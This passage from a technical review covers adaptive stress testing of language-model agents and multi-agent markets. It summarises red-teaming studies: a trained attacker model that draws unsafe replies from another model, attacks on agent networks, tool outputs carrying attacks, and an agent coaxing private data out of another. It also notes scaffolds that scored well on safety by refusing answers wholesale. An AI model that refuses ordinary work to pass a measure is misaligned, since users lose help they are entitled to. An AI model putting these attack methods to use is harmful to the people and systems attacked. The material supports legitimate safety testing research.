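To return to the start of round 14, where the damaging outages begin, the search has to repeat 1,300 calls, and it succeeds 27% of the time. For a 99% chance of repeating the whole run, no more than about one call in 200,000 can come out differently. With standard serving software, calls change far more often than that. If load changed an agent's order as often as it changed the final answers in Xin and colleagues' maths test, a single round of 100 calls would come out the same about 8% of the time.

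### The same random number can pick a different token

If the same outages and seeds always produce the same run, tree search can return to any node. Comparing two runs is harder. To find out what the outage in round 14 did, an engineer would rerun the market without it and keep everything else the same. Differential AST makes a similar comparison by running two versions of a system on the same seeds. But once the outage has changed an agent's prompt, it is no longer clear what keeping everything else the same means.

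*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows why this matters for finding the step that caused a failure. Shah's tool reconstructs the agent's context at a given step, has the model choose again, and runs the rest of the task many times. It then measures how much the probability of a bad outcome changes. All the later steps are also chosen again with new random numbers, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter because rerunning from there gives the decisive step another chance to come out differently. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step at which a new choice still reliably changes the probability of a bad outcome.

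Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, built a four-step example in which two steps have no influence on the outcome. Of the other two, one retrieves information and the last step acts on it correctly 90% of the time. When the later steps used fresh random numbers, redrawing the irrelevant first step changed the outcome exactly as much as redrawing the decisive retrieval step. When Mahale kept the original random numbers for the later steps, both irrelevant steps correctly scored zero. But in about one run in ten, the retrieval step also scored zero, because its direct effect and its effect through the last step cancelled out. Reusing random numbers is therefore better than drawing fresh ones, but a step that scores zero may still have affected the outcome.

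With a language model, sharing the numbers is also less effective than it sounds. A common way to sample is to lay the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and take the token on which a random number lands. Say a buyer in the market has three options, each a single token, and an outage makes haggling more attractive:

| Token | Probability without outage | Numbers that select it | Probability with outage | Numbers that select it | Overlap |
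|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| wait | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.1 |
| haggle | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.2 |

The two runs pick the same token only if the random number falls where their intervals for that token overlap, which happens with probability 0.6. The number 0.7, for instance, gives "wait" in one run and "haggle" in the other. The outage left the probability of "wait" unchanged but shifted its interval, so most of the numbers that used to select "wait" now select something else.

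Mahale gives the general formula. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ in the two runs, and $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the running totals up to that token, the probability of agreement is

$$\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ \min(P_i, Q_i) - \max(P_{i-1}, Q_{i-1})\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the example it is 0.2, so no method of drawing the two tokens together can make them agree more than 80% of the time. A procedure called maximal coupling reaches that limit. It keeps the first run's token in the second run with probability $q_i/p_i$, or always if the token has become more probable. Otherwise it draws from the tokens whose probability has risen. Here a "wait" or a "haggle" is always kept, while a "buy" is kept 60% of the time and otherwise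 becomes "haggle". Agreement is $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$, and the second run still draws "haggle" with its correct probability of 40%. The procedure requires an extra model computation per token because it needs both sets of probabilities at once.

In Mahale's main test, with 32 tokens and a total variation of 0.179, the two samples matched with probability 0.821 under maximal coupling and 0.412 under a shared random number. When he varied the vocabulary from 32 to 100,000 tokens at a total variation of 0.18, the probability stayed at 0.82 under maximal coupling but ranged from 0.631 down to 0.0044 under a shared random number. These figures come from synthetic distributions, and Mahale has not run the comparison on a language model. He cautions that the figures depend heavily on how he generated the distributions, except for the limit of 1 minus total variation.

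Agreement also depends on the order of the tokens. If the sampler in the example had listed "haggle" before "wait", the shared number would have given agreement of 0.8, the maximum possible. Some samplers don't use a line. SGLang's sampler, as LMSYS describes it, adds seeded noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If each token receives the same noise in both runs, this method gives agreement of 0.75 in the example, whatever the order. Mahale's worst figures may therefore have little bearing on a market served by SGLang.

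One of his recommendations applies to any sampler and adds little overhead. The random number for each call should depend on a fixed label, such as the run, agent and round. If all 100 agents instead draw in turn from one generator, a single extra call shifts the random numbers for every later call.

Even maximal coupling only delays divergence between two runs. Suppose an outage changes the next-token probabilities by a total variation distance of 0.01 at each token while the two texts still match. Under maximal coupling, a 200-token message then comes out identical in both runs with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. After a few rounds, the conversations in the two markets will differ. A single pair of runs then shows very little about the effect of the outage, so the engineer has to compare averages over many pairs.

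### Working without exact replay

The simplest way around the problem is for the test program to store every model reply and tool result, then return the stored versions on replay. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services (*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, 2026) replace the model with prepared replies of this kind so that they can test the rest of the agent like ordinary software. Pan and colleagues let the model compute as usual but force it to output the recorded tokens, and they also reproduce the recorded tool delays. This cut the variation in total running time from 26% to 0.7% on one task and from 115% to 1.3% on the other. They were comparing server speeds, so it didn't matter that the agent no longer made decisions.

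In AST, a recording can return the search to any situation it has already visited, even with a hosted model, but it holds no replies to new prompts. The search must call the model for those and store the replies, much as the driving-planner study in the next section cached its model's outputs. From then on, the search reuses the stored reply whenever it returns to that situation, even if the model would rarely give that reply. Suppose the two outages in rounds 14 and 15 freeze the market only when one large seller gives a reply that the model produces once in 50 times. If that reply is the one stored, AST would report a failure with a probability of 1 in 3,600, when the true figure is 1 in 180,000. A tester who fixes a single seed for all model calls and searches only over outages makes the same mistake.

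Saving the whole state of the market avoids repeating the calls. The program stores the agents' messages, memories and pending actions, the order book and the simulated clock, and later starts as many copies from that point as the search needs. *BazaarBench* did this once, copying a saved market to try out different models. The ACAS X researchers could not, because the software they tested kept hidden state. Language-model agents are easier to copy because the surrounding program usually sends the model the full conversation with every call, so the tester can store the state as text and data. Copying also avoids rerunning the shared opening rounds, which later becomes important for the budget.

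A snapshot has to include every component that holds state, so the tester needs access to those components, and AST no longer treats the system as a black box. A snapshot also covers only the simulation. Restoring one can't unsend an email or bring back yesterday's version of a website, so Shah limits his tool to simulated tools without real side effects. Two copies started from the same snapshot will still diverge unless the model calls after it are repeatable.

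Shah found that a model on a local machine replays exactly from a fixed seed if it handles one request at a time. This requires no special kernels but loses the efficiency of batching. Gond and colleagues' server produced 845 tokens per second with ten requests in progress, or about 85 for each. At that rate, a market run of 2,000 calls with 200 tokens each, made one at a time, would take close to 80 minutes. Repeating the run 2,000 times, the number of iterations in the aircraft search, would take about 110 days. The model must also be small enough to run locally. If the deployed agents use a stronger hosted model, a test on the local model is repeatable but resembles the real system less closely.

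The remaining option is to accept that runs differ and change what the search looks for. A node in the tree then stands for a sequence of disturbances, such as "no outage in rounds 1 to 13, outage in round 14", and no longer for a single state. Each visit to the node produces a different market. Let $f(x)$ be the share of runs with disturbance sequence $x$ that end in failure. The search looks for the sequence with the largest value of

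$$p(x)\,f(x),$$

the probability that these disturbances occur and the system then fails.

The ordinary AST reward is unsuitable for this. Suppose one pair of outages always freezes the market and another, equally probable pair freezes it half the time. The second failure is half as likely, a difference of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. But with a bonus of 100 for each failure, the second pair's average return is about 50 points lower. Adding a third outage lowers the return by only 3.9 points, so the search would add outages until failure was certain and miss failures that are more probable overall but don't occur on every run. The tester should instead run each sequence several times, estimate $f(x)$, and score the sequence by $\log p(x) + \log f(x)$, using the average miss distance when none of the runs fails. It should also stop keeping the best single run, since that run's result may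 be due to luck.

Failures that occur in only some runs can be the ones that matter most. In the invented market, the single outage in round 14, which has a probability of about 1 in 73, was a near miss. If it froze the market in 3% of runs, the combined probability would be about 1 in 2,400, higher than for the two outages that freeze it every time. Ten runs with that outage would show no failure 74% of the time. With 100 runs, the chance of seeing none falls to 5%, but judging that one sequence would take 200,000 model calls. In a search with the aircraft settings, even ten runs per iteration would raise the total from 4 million calls to 40 million. The tester ends up with a list of outages, an estimate of how often they freeze the market, and a recording of one run in which they did, rather than a list of seeds.

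## Experiments that stress test a single language model

The payment outage in the invented market is an easy disturbance to search over because it either happens or doesn't, and the payment company's records would show how often. Most of what reaches a language-model agent is text, which can vary in countless ways and has no obvious probability. At least two research groups have nevertheless applied AST to language models. One kept a likelihood in the reward but changed what it measures, and the other limited the disturbances to a short list and dropped the likelihood. Both experiments test the second condition from the aircraft work, that disturbances are few and have known probabilities, and the fifth, that the system under test is clearly separate from its environment.

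### An attacker that writes likely text

In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to make another produce unsafe text. The attacker and the model under test, which they call the defender, both started as copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. Only the attacker's weights were updated. Each run started from a harmless Reddit conversation. The attacker added a passage, the defender continued from there, and the two alternated for three turns.

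Write $s$ for the conversation so far, $a$ for the attacker's passage and $s'$ for the defender's reply. The attacker's reward is

$$R = \alpha\,u(s') + \zeta\,u(a, s') + \gamma\,\frac{\log p_{\text{defender}}(a \mid s)}{\text{len}(a)} .$$

Here $u$ is a score between 0 and 1 from Llama Guard 3, a classifier that detects unsafe text, and $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The first term scores the reply alone. The second scores the passage and the reply together, because two harmless passages can be harmful in combination. The last term is the log-probability that the defender assigns to the attacker's passage, divided by the passage's length in tokens.

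The attacker was trained by preference optimisation, which developers normally use to make models more helpful. At each turn it wrote two passages, and the defender replied to both. Training made the attacker more likely to write the passage with the higher reward. The conversation continued from both replies, so three turns produced a tree with seven pairs of passages. The researchers collected new pairs throughout training, so the attacker kept learning from its latest attempts.

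After the attacker was trained, 39% of the defender's replies were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best alternative, a model fine-tuned on prompts known to draw toxic text, and 2.6% for an untrained copy of Llama. The untrained copy serves as plain Monte Carlo sampling. Monte Carlo found no failures in the aircraft work, but here it drew an unsafe reply about once in 38 attempts, so these failures were not rare. All the figures come from one random seed, and the same classifier trained and graded the attacker, so some of the gain may come from the classifier's mistakes.

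Hardy and colleagues also trained attackers from three other models and tested every attacker against every defender. The mean unsafe score depended almost entirely on the attacker. Across the four defenders, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 with an attacker based on Mistral 7B, and from 0.06 to 0.07 with one based on the much smaller TinyLlama. A tester who had only the TinyLlama attacker would have thought all four defenders were fairly safe.

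The researchers also used the attacks to train GPT-2, an old model without safety training, to avoid such passages. The unsafe score of its replies roughly halved.

### What "likely" means for a piece of text

The disturbance model in this experiment is the defender's own probability distribution. A passage counts as likely if the defender might have generated it, whether or not any user would write it. Hardy and colleagues chose this measure because they want examples for safety training that resemble what the model produces when it continues a text. But their measurements show that it is a poor guide to what people write. The defender gave a set of human-written adversarial prompts a lower probability than the trained attacker's passages.

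Dividing by length changes the meaning further. Suppose two messages each make an agent fail:

| Message | Tokens | Probability of each token | Log-probability | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 0.1 | −11.5 | −2.3 |
| Long | 20 | 0.3 | −24.1 | −1.2 |

The short message has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the long one about 1 in 29 billion. AST as Lee and colleagues defined it would return the short message, which is almost 300,000 times more probable. If both messages have the same unsafe scores, the *ASTPrompter* reward is higher for the long one, because its average token is less surprising. The *ASTPrompter* reward therefore favours the most fluent failure, which can be very improbable.

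Dividing by message length is still useful because every extra token lowers the total, so a search that used the total would favour short messages regardless of content. The total also measures the probability of one exact wording, and the wording seldom matters. If a seller can phrase a refusal in a million equally likely ways, each phrasing is a million times less probable than the refusal. To find out how likely a refusal is, a tester needs the sum of the probabilities of all the phrasings, which neither version of the reward provides.

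Averages per token can also make large differences look small. Hardy and colleagues report that their inputs are 2.1 times more likely, which matches the per-token gap between their attacker and an earlier method, AdvPrompter. Over a 20-token passage, that gap compounds to a factor of about three million. The same arithmetic weakens their claim that the attack causes almost no change from ordinary text. The attacker's average log-probability per token is 0.6 lower than the untrained model's, which makes a 20-token passage about 160,000 times less probable.

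The attacker's behavior also depends on the weight $\gamma$, which was 0.25 in the main experiment. A passage could therefore lose a full unit of log-probability per token and make up for it with a quarter of a point on the weighted unsafe scores. Unlike the original AST reward, this one trades probability against severity, at a rate the researchers chose. When they varied $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the attackers ranged from those that drew more unsafe replies with stranger text to those that drew fewer with less strange text.

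### Nine changes to a driver's prompt

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2026) gave the search far less freedom. A language model drove a simulated car on a motorway. At each step it read a description of the positions, speeds, accelerations and lanes of its own car and the five nearest vehicles, then chose to change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The search froze the simulation at one time step and changed only the prompt, not the traffic.

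Nine changes to the prompt were available. Two set the driving style to conservative or aggressive. Four each removed one kind of measurement, such as speed. The other three were removing the worked examples, adding noise to the numbers and shuffling the order of the details. A prompt has one of two styles and comes with or without examples, noise and shuffling, which makes 16 combinations. At least one of the four measurements has to stay, which leaves 15 possible sets of measurements. Each frozen moment therefore has 16 × 15 = 240 possible prompts.

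The tree is larger than that because making the same changes in a different order leads to the same prompt by a different path. The researchers count 17,320 paths, including some that remove all four measurements. Excluding those leaves 12,232.

For each prompt, the model answered five times, and the researchers tried three ways of scoring the answers. One is the entropy of the chosen actions,

$$H = -\eta \sum_a \frac{C_a}{5} \log \frac{C_a}{5},$$

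where $C_a$ is the number of answers that chose action $a$ and $\eta$ scales the result to between 0 and 1. Five identical answers score 0, a three-to-two split scores 0.41, and five different answers score 1. A second measure of disagreement rises faster and gives the same split 0.73. Neither measures failure as such, since a driver may be torn between two safe actions. The third score comes closer: it is the average reward that the simulator assigns to the chosen actions, with the sign reversed. The simulator rewards speed and penalises collisions, so a high score points to slow driving or a crash.

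The search received the change in the score after each step. If $U_k$ is the score after $k$ changes and $U_0 = 0$, the rewards along a path add up to

$$(U_1 - U_0) + (U_2 - U_1) + \dots + (U_K - U_{K-1}) = U_K .$$

Only the final prompt counts. The sum has no probability term, so it does not penalize the search more for a prompt with three missing measurements than for a prompt with one.

Testing all 240 prompts five times each at 20 different moments requires 24,000 answers. Chakraborty and colleagues put the price at $95 with a hosted model at September 2025 rates, though they give a figure of more than $100 in their main text. At about $5 per moment, testing every prompt is affordable, so a search is unnecessary. The experiment is more useful as a trial of the method for cases with too many prompts to test them all.

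In driving tests of three small models, Llama 3.2 3B gave three or more different actions on about 60% of the prompts visited, compared with about half for Dolphin 3.0 8B and a quarter for Qwen 3 8B. Searches limited to around 60 prompts gave nearly the same shares as searches with ten times as many iterations. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that partial searches are efficient, and a small sample does seem to describe these models well. But a search that steers toward problem prompts should find uncertain answers more often than a full survey does, and these shares give little sign that the partial searches did so.

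The effect of each change depended heavily on which other changes were made with it. In one scene with Llama, removing the lane information raised disagreement from 0 to 0.94 under one combination of settings and lowered it from 0.87 to 0 under another. A tester who tried each change by itself would have missed this. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because each score is based on five answers. A model that is equally likely to choose either of two actions gives the same answer all five times in one case out of 16. The researchers cached the answers for the tree search, so the search reused any chance results.

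Qwen was least certain when another vehicle was merging close by. In that scene, it chose three or more different actions for each of 33 prompts. Removing position or speed information tended to increase the disagreement among its answers, while adding noise reduced it. In another scene, Qwen slowed down however the search changed the prompt.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran smaller tests with Qwen in two other settings. When Qwen steered a robot through a crowd of 20 simulated people, many of the prompts led it to head away from its goal, turn towards someone or exceed the speed limit. When it controlled a lunar lander in random wind, removing the position consistently led to poor choices.

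This design lacks several parts of AST, most importantly the likelihood. The researchers note that a tester could penalise the removal of sensors that seldom fail, and a car maker would have the failure rates to do so. But an aggressive driving style and missing examples have no failure rates, because the operator chooses both, so they belong to the system under test. If the search finds that a planner crashes when told to drive fast, the operator should change the instruction, but the search hasn't found a failure that the environment is likely to cause.

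Each test also covers only a single frozen moment. A bad answer at that moment may do no harm, because a car that wrongly speeds up can brake a second later. Nor can these tests find a failure that needs two bad moments in a row, like the pair of outages in the market. When the researchers used their results to choose prompts during ten complete drives, some of the drives ended in crashes, but they found it hard to cause crashes consistently. Only one language model acted in each test. The people in the crowd followed a fixed collision-avoidance program, so they could react to the robot but could not misread its intentions or pass a mistake on. Chakraborty and colleagues say they left out adversarial behaviour by other agents over several steps and hope to combine it with changes to the prompt.

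### Faults chosen by hand

Many testers use a short list of faults instead of a search. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run with its real tools, then runs the agent again on the stored responses with exactly one of them altered. Its list has 12 types of fault in three groups: tools that fail openly, tools that return bad data without an error, and tools whose output contains an attack. Each type has ten scenarios, for a total of 120. Of the five agents tested, the best passed 105 scenarios and the worst passed 77.

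The agents coped well with open failures such as timeouts, passing an average of between 8.6 and 10 scenarios out of ten. With stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, the averages fell to between 4.2 and 5.2. When asked for the current population of India, three agents reported a figure from the 2011 census as the latest, although the response included the year. When software retried the failed call, the weakest agent passed all ten timeout scenarios instead of three, but retrying did not help with stale data. The payment outage in the invented market may therefore be one of the milder disturbances. A week-old stock list would show the agents no error message and could do more damage.

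Bad search results have a similar effect. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced an agent's search engine with a language model that writes one document for each query. Each document looks trustworthy or dubious, is relevant or irrelevant, and is true or false, and the experimenter sets the probability of each. Across 12 systems and 33,600 runs, the average share of correct answers fell from 66% with good documents to 30% when every document was bad in one of these respects. With irrelevant documents, the search agent Search-R1 gave wrong answers in 79% of runs, up from 20%, while the GPT-5 systems mostly declined to answer or kept searching until their budget ran out.

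Rousseau and colleagues give partial or even full credit for declining when the evidence is bad. That is sensible for one agent, but a population can fail because each agent does what such a test rewards. In the market, declining means waiting, and if most agents wait, orders go unfilled and the market freezes.

*DeepStress* draws each document's properties at random with set probabilities, which is close to a disturbance model. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) does the same for tools, with eight types of fault and a probability that any one call fails. AST could search with both models, but the experimenters chose the probabilities, so the failure it ranked as most likely would only reflect their settings. In *DeepStress*, the tester also can't be sure which disturbance has occurred. When human annotators checked a sample of its documents, 13 of their 69 judgements on supposedly accurate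 ones identified an error.

These lists vary one thing at a time, which makes the results easy to interpret but limits what the tests can find. Mazumder and Lia did not test combined or cascading faults, and *DeepStress* kept two properties perfect while it degraded the third. More disturbance also doesn't always make a model perform worse. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 was almost perfect when the test moved it to a new place every ten steps, but did worse at some intermediate frequencies. A tester who tries only the mildest and harshest settings can therefore miss the one where the model performs worst.

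*AgentPerturb* (2026) tested three ways of corrupting information at each of four places where it can go wrong, and found that the place mattered more than the kind of corruption. This is encouraging for a search, because testing a few kinds of fault in many places may cover most of what matters.

The search in a stress test should not be allowed to rewrite the agent's decisions, because it will always do so if it can. *Alpha* (2026) compared a language model with a scripted program as the planner for a robot arm, in 75 pairs of runs with matching seeds. In the 60 pairs where the test left the planner's output alone, both planners succeeded in the same 33. In the other 15, the test corrupted the planner's output, and the scripted program succeeded in all of them and the language model in none.

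### What the search should control in a population

This rule is harder to apply in a market because each agent is part of every other agent's environment. A seller's message is a disturbance when the tester is examining one buyer, but part of the system when the tester is examining the whole market. In the aircraft simulator, the boundary between the system and its disturbances ran through the pilot, whereas in a population test it has to run through or around 100 agents.

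The choice also determines the size of the search. The table is based on the market described earlier, with 100 agents, 20 rounds, 2,000 model calls and one tool response per call.

| What the search chooses | Choices | Growth with the number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the payment service is down | 2 per round | None |
| One faulty tool response, from 12 types of fault | 24,000 per run | Proportional |
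| Any combination of faulty tool responses | About 10¹¹¹ per round | Exponential |
| How many agents run on each of three models | 5,151 per run | Roughly the square |
| One agent's decision, changed once to one of two alternatives | 4,000 per run | Proportional |
| Every agent's decision, from three options each | About 5 × 10⁴⁷ per round | Exponential |

Outside events come closest to the aircraft setting. An outage, a jump in demand or a new regulation affects the whole market, so the number of choices is the same for 100 agents as for 10,000. The probabilities can be estimated from incident records and sales histories, but the estimates should account for the fact that disruptions tend to last. In the invented market, outages in different rounds were independent. If an outage had an even chance of continuing into the next round, the probability of the pair of outages in rounds 14 and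 15 would be about 1 in 280 instead of 1 in 3,600. AST can handle this as long as the simulator's state includes whether the service is already down.

It is harder to estimate the probability of events that consist of text. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) gave several multi-agent systems prompts with contradictions, too much material, ambiguous references and outdated information. The disturbance enters only through the prompt, which keeps the search small, but nobody knows how often real prompts contain such a mixture. A company that already runs the system could estimate this by labeling a sample of its past requests.

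The number of tool faults grows with the number of agents, since each agent makes its own calls. Service logs record how often calls time out or return an error, but not how often a tool returns an old price as if it were current, which is the kind of fault that the agents in the *AgentCheck* tests handled worst. Estimating that rate requires checking a random sample of responses against the correct values.

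The fault rate also determines whether single faults are worth testing. The mildest setting in *ReliabilityBench* makes 5% to 10% of calls fail, which in the market would mean 100 to 200 faults per run. Even at a rate of one call in 1,000, about 59% of runs would contain two or more faults. A search limited to one fault would then cover a minority of normal operation, while allowing two raises the number of choices from 24,000 to about 288 million. The tester can reduce that number by searching over faults in shared tools, such as one price feed that all the agents read. If the agents are interchangeable, the tester can also search over how many agents a fault hits instead of which ones. For one type of fault, that leaves 101 possibilities per round instead of 2¹⁰⁰. This shortcut doesn't work for a large seller, whose faults matter more than other agents'.

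The mix of models and personas is a disturbance only in some markets. A firm that deploys all 100 agents chooses their models and instructions, so the mix is part of its design, as the driving style was in the motorway tests. On an open platform, customers bring their own agents, so the operator does not choose the mix. Registration data could show how common each model is, but personas are harder to count because customers write their own instructions and may not share them. The tester also cannot save money by using one model to stand in for another. Chakraborty and colleagues found that each model drove in its own way, and they argue against such proxies.

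The mix stays fixed during a run, like the starting positions in the aircraft encounters, so a tester could draw a few dozen mixes from the registration data and search for damaging events within each. The number of mixes grows with the number of agents, but far more slowly than the number of ways to assign a model to each agent. With three models and 100 agents, there are again about 5 × 10⁴⁷ such assignments.

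The agents' own sampled outputs have the best disturbance model, because a language model on a private server computes the probability of every token it writes. In *ASTPrompter*, likelihood under the model was a weak substitute for how likely users were to write a message. But in a market where every agent runs on the same model that computes the likelihood, that model does generate the messages. The calculation must use the sender's instructions and memory, since the receiver's context would give different probabilities.

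However, adding these probabilities to the AST reward unchanged would ruin it. Each outage lowers the log-probability of a run by 3.9. If each reply has 200 tokens, raising the average log-probability of one reply by 0.02 per token adds 4, which is more than avoiding an outage adds. A run contains 2,000 replies, or 400,000 tokens, so the search would mostly make their wording as conventional as possible.

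The tester can avoid this by running the same agent many times in the same situation and counting how often it buys, waits or haggles. If it haggles in 20% of cases, a run in which it haggles loses 1.6 points, a penalty on the same scale as the one for an outage. The estimate sums over all the wordings of a decision, so message length no longer affects the penalty. However, this method needs extra model calls for each situation, and 20 samples will usually miss a decision that the agent makes 1% of the time.

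Searching over every agent's decision is still infeasible, with 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations per round, and for many small agents it would be largely pointless. Suppose 100 buyers each haggle with probability 0.2, or 0.4 after an outage, as in the previous section's example. If they choose independently, about 20 haggle in a normal round, and the chance that 40 or more do is below 1 in 200,000. After an outage, an average of 40 haggle. The outage, a shared event with a probability of 2%, therefore moves the market further than chance variation in the agents' choices almost ever would.

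That argument assumes that the choices are independent and that no agent matters much more than the rest. A large seller who holds back stock affects everyone at once, so the search should control that seller's decisions along with the outages. Choices also stop being independent if an ordinary buyer claims in round 3 that a seller is unreliable and other agents record the claim in memory. The tester can look for such cases by letting the search change one decision by one agent in one round, provided that it picks only decisions the agent sometimes makes and includes their probability in the probability of the run. In *Alpha*, by contrast, the test replaced the corrupted planner's decisions with ones the planner had not made. The market has 4,000 possible single-decision changes, and the tester has to try each one in several runs.

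## Tools that search multi-agent applications for failures

Trying 4,000 changed decisions in the invented market would amount to an AST search over a population. Researchers have run smaller searches on multi-agent software, most of which involve a handful of agents and ignore how likely a disturbance is. These searches are still useful precedents because their designers had to decide what to vary and what could guide the search in place of the distance between aircraft.

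### Fuzzing a team of agents

Fuzzing tests software by running it many times on automatically altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any altered input that makes the program do something new, and builds later tests from it. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts this technique to applications in which several language-model agents share a task. One of its test applications, ShortsMaker, produces short videos with four agents: a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director who assembles the result.

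Ordinary fuzzers watch for crashes and count the lines of code that a test executes, which helps little here because an agent that does the wrong job seldom crashes the program. FLARE therefore starts by having language models read the application's source code, prompts and settings. One model writes a specification of how the agents depend on one another, when the work should end, what each agent should do, and which tools it should call. Another lists the behaviours that the tests should reach. For each agent, these are its tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: taking three empty turns in a row, carrying on after the work is finished, and drifting away from the assigned job. For the group, they are the legal orders in which the agents can speak. ShortsMaker has one legal order if the developer fixes the sequence and two if the agents speak freely, because the voice actor and the graphic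 designer can then go in either order.

Each test combines a task for the application, the model settings of its agents and their initial order. FLARE picks a stored test at random, favouring those with high weights, and alters it. It can give one agent a different model or temperature, and in applications where agents speak freely it can shuffle the order. According to the paper's introduction, FLARE also alters the user's input, but in the method section the task stays fixed because a new task would make the specification wrong. Variety in the tasks comes from the starting set, which a language model writes. After each run, a model matches the log against the list of behaviours. If the run covered a new behaviour, FLARE raises the weights of the stored test and of the kind of alteration that produced it. Otherwise it lowers both.

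When the time limit expires, two models review the logs. One looks for violations of the specification, and the other checks its findings. They exchange arguments until they agree or reach the round limit.

Hui and colleagues tried FLARE on 16 small open-source applications, each with 80 to 550 lines of code. The tests covered 96.9% of the legal interaction paths, compared with 87.4% for the best result from three other fuzzers. They also covered 91.1% of the single-agent behaviours, a negligible improvement on the other fuzzers' best result of 90.1%. The researchers attribute this small difference to the agents being so simple that an ordinary run exercises most of what they do.

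FLARE found 61 failures, of which five were crashes and 56 were previously unknown failures specific to multi-agent systems. The paper's introduction counts the crashes separately from the 61, but its detailed breakdown includes them. In 25 of the 56, an agent did its task badly. For example, one agent told to analyse property in Rome worked on data for Milan. Another 16 involved tools. In one of these, an agent wrote a script that needed software that wasn't installed, and the error ended the whole task. In 11 cases the group stopped too early or could not stop, and in four an agent spoke out of turn.

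The clearest interaction failure was in ShortsMaker. Its director had to assemble the video and immediately afterwards declare the work finished, but the settings barred any agent from speaking twice in succession. The director could therefore never end the workflow, and the agents looped. As with the three aircraft whose agreements contradicted one another, each part made sense separately. But the aircraft failure needed an unusual encounter, while this one follows from the settings and should occur in almost any ordinary run, so FLARE's contribution was detecting the failure rather than finding rare conditions that cause it.

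The other fuzzers reported between two and six crashes and nothing else, because they cannot judge whether an agent did its job. This makes it unclear how much FLARE's search itself achieved. Hui and colleagues did not run FLARE's two judges on the other fuzzers' logs, which would have separated the effect of better tests from the effect of better judging. When Gemini 3 Pro replaced GPT-4.1 inside FLARE, the number of multi-agent failures rose from 56 to 67 even though measured coverage fell to 90.6% of paths and 81.6% of single-agent behaviours, which suggests that the judging matters a good deal. Human reviewers confirmed 61 of the 64 parts of the original specifications, but the paper reports no such review of the failures, so the accuracy of the count depends on the reliability of the judge models, which the next section discusses.

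FLARE alters only things the developer chooses, so in AST terms it varies the system under test rather than the environment, as the motorway tests did when they varied the driving style. It does not inject faults such as stale data or a payment outage, though its loop could do so with little change.

Coverage of speaking orders would also stop being a useful measure in a large group. If every order is allowed, five agents can speak in 120 orders, ten in 3.6 million and 100 in about 10¹⁵⁸. No tester could cover a measurable fraction of the orders for 100 agents, so testing a market would require a much coarser list of behaviours.

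### Evolving the connections between agents

In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) searched over designs for the system's scaffold, the program that connects several calls to a language model, for instance by making copies of it debate or giving them different roles. The search starts from seven scaffolds designed by people. In each generation, a language model writes new ones by changing an existing scaffold or combining two.

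AgentBreeder chooses the parents by grouping scaffolds with similar names and code, then keeping each group's Pareto front, the scaffolds that no other in the group beats on one score without doing worse on the other. Choosing within groups stops one successful family of designs from crowding out the rest.

In the adversarial mode, the two scores are accuracy on a reading comprehension test and the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts. Unsafe designs emerge because the selection rewards them, without anyone telling the model that writes the scaffolds to produce them. The same could happen to a developer whose measure of success contains a mistake. After ten generations, the worst scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the held-out prompts, compared with 76.8% for the worst of the original seven. Its reading score was about average for the original designs, so a developer who checked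 only capability would not have noticed the problem.

The evidence that evolution made the scaffolds less safe is weak, however. Each of those two percentages has a margin of ±4.8 points, so their ranges overlap. Results for the same scaffold also varied far more than that between experiments. The scaffold that assigns roles gave unsafe answers 46% of the time in this experiment. In the paper's defensive experiment it scored 18% for safety, which implies 82% unsafe answers, slightly more than the worst scaffold that evolution produced.

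Rosser and Foerster conclude that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model than strengthen it, but their own adversarial results fit this poorly. The most unsafe of the seven original scaffolds was a single agent reasoning step by step, and the evolved scaffold with the best reading score was unsafe only 26% of the time.

The defensive mode rewards safe answers, and Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds could score well simply by refusing to answer. One scaffold reached 95% on safety while its score on a helpfulness test dropped from 87% to 50%. The search had optimised the measure it was given, much as the pedestrian-crossing search did when it produced collisions that were the pedestrian's fault.

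*ATLAS* searches for ways to attack a network of agents without changing the network itself. It treats the search as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Reinforcement learning normally uses the same model, so ATLAS is similar in form to AST. About 86% of its attacks succeeded, slightly more than with the best earlier method, and it used roughly half as many queries.

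### Rewriting one agent's instructions

In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) simulated three agents that communicate through mock versions of applications such as Gmail and Messenger. An owner shares private information with a holder, and an outsider then tries to extract it over several exchanges. After each round of simulations, a language model reads the transcripts and writes new instructions for the outsider. Zhang and Yang considered training a specialised attacker, as the *ASTPrompter* team did, but judged it impractical because evaluating each attempt requires a whole conversation.

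The score measures how soon the information leaks. It is 1 if the holder gives everything away in its first action, declines as the leak comes later, and is 0 if nothing leaks. Unlike the AST reward, it grades failures by severity, but it provides no miss distance. A conversation in which the holder almost gave in scores 0, the same as one in which it refused outright, so many new instructions produce no signal.

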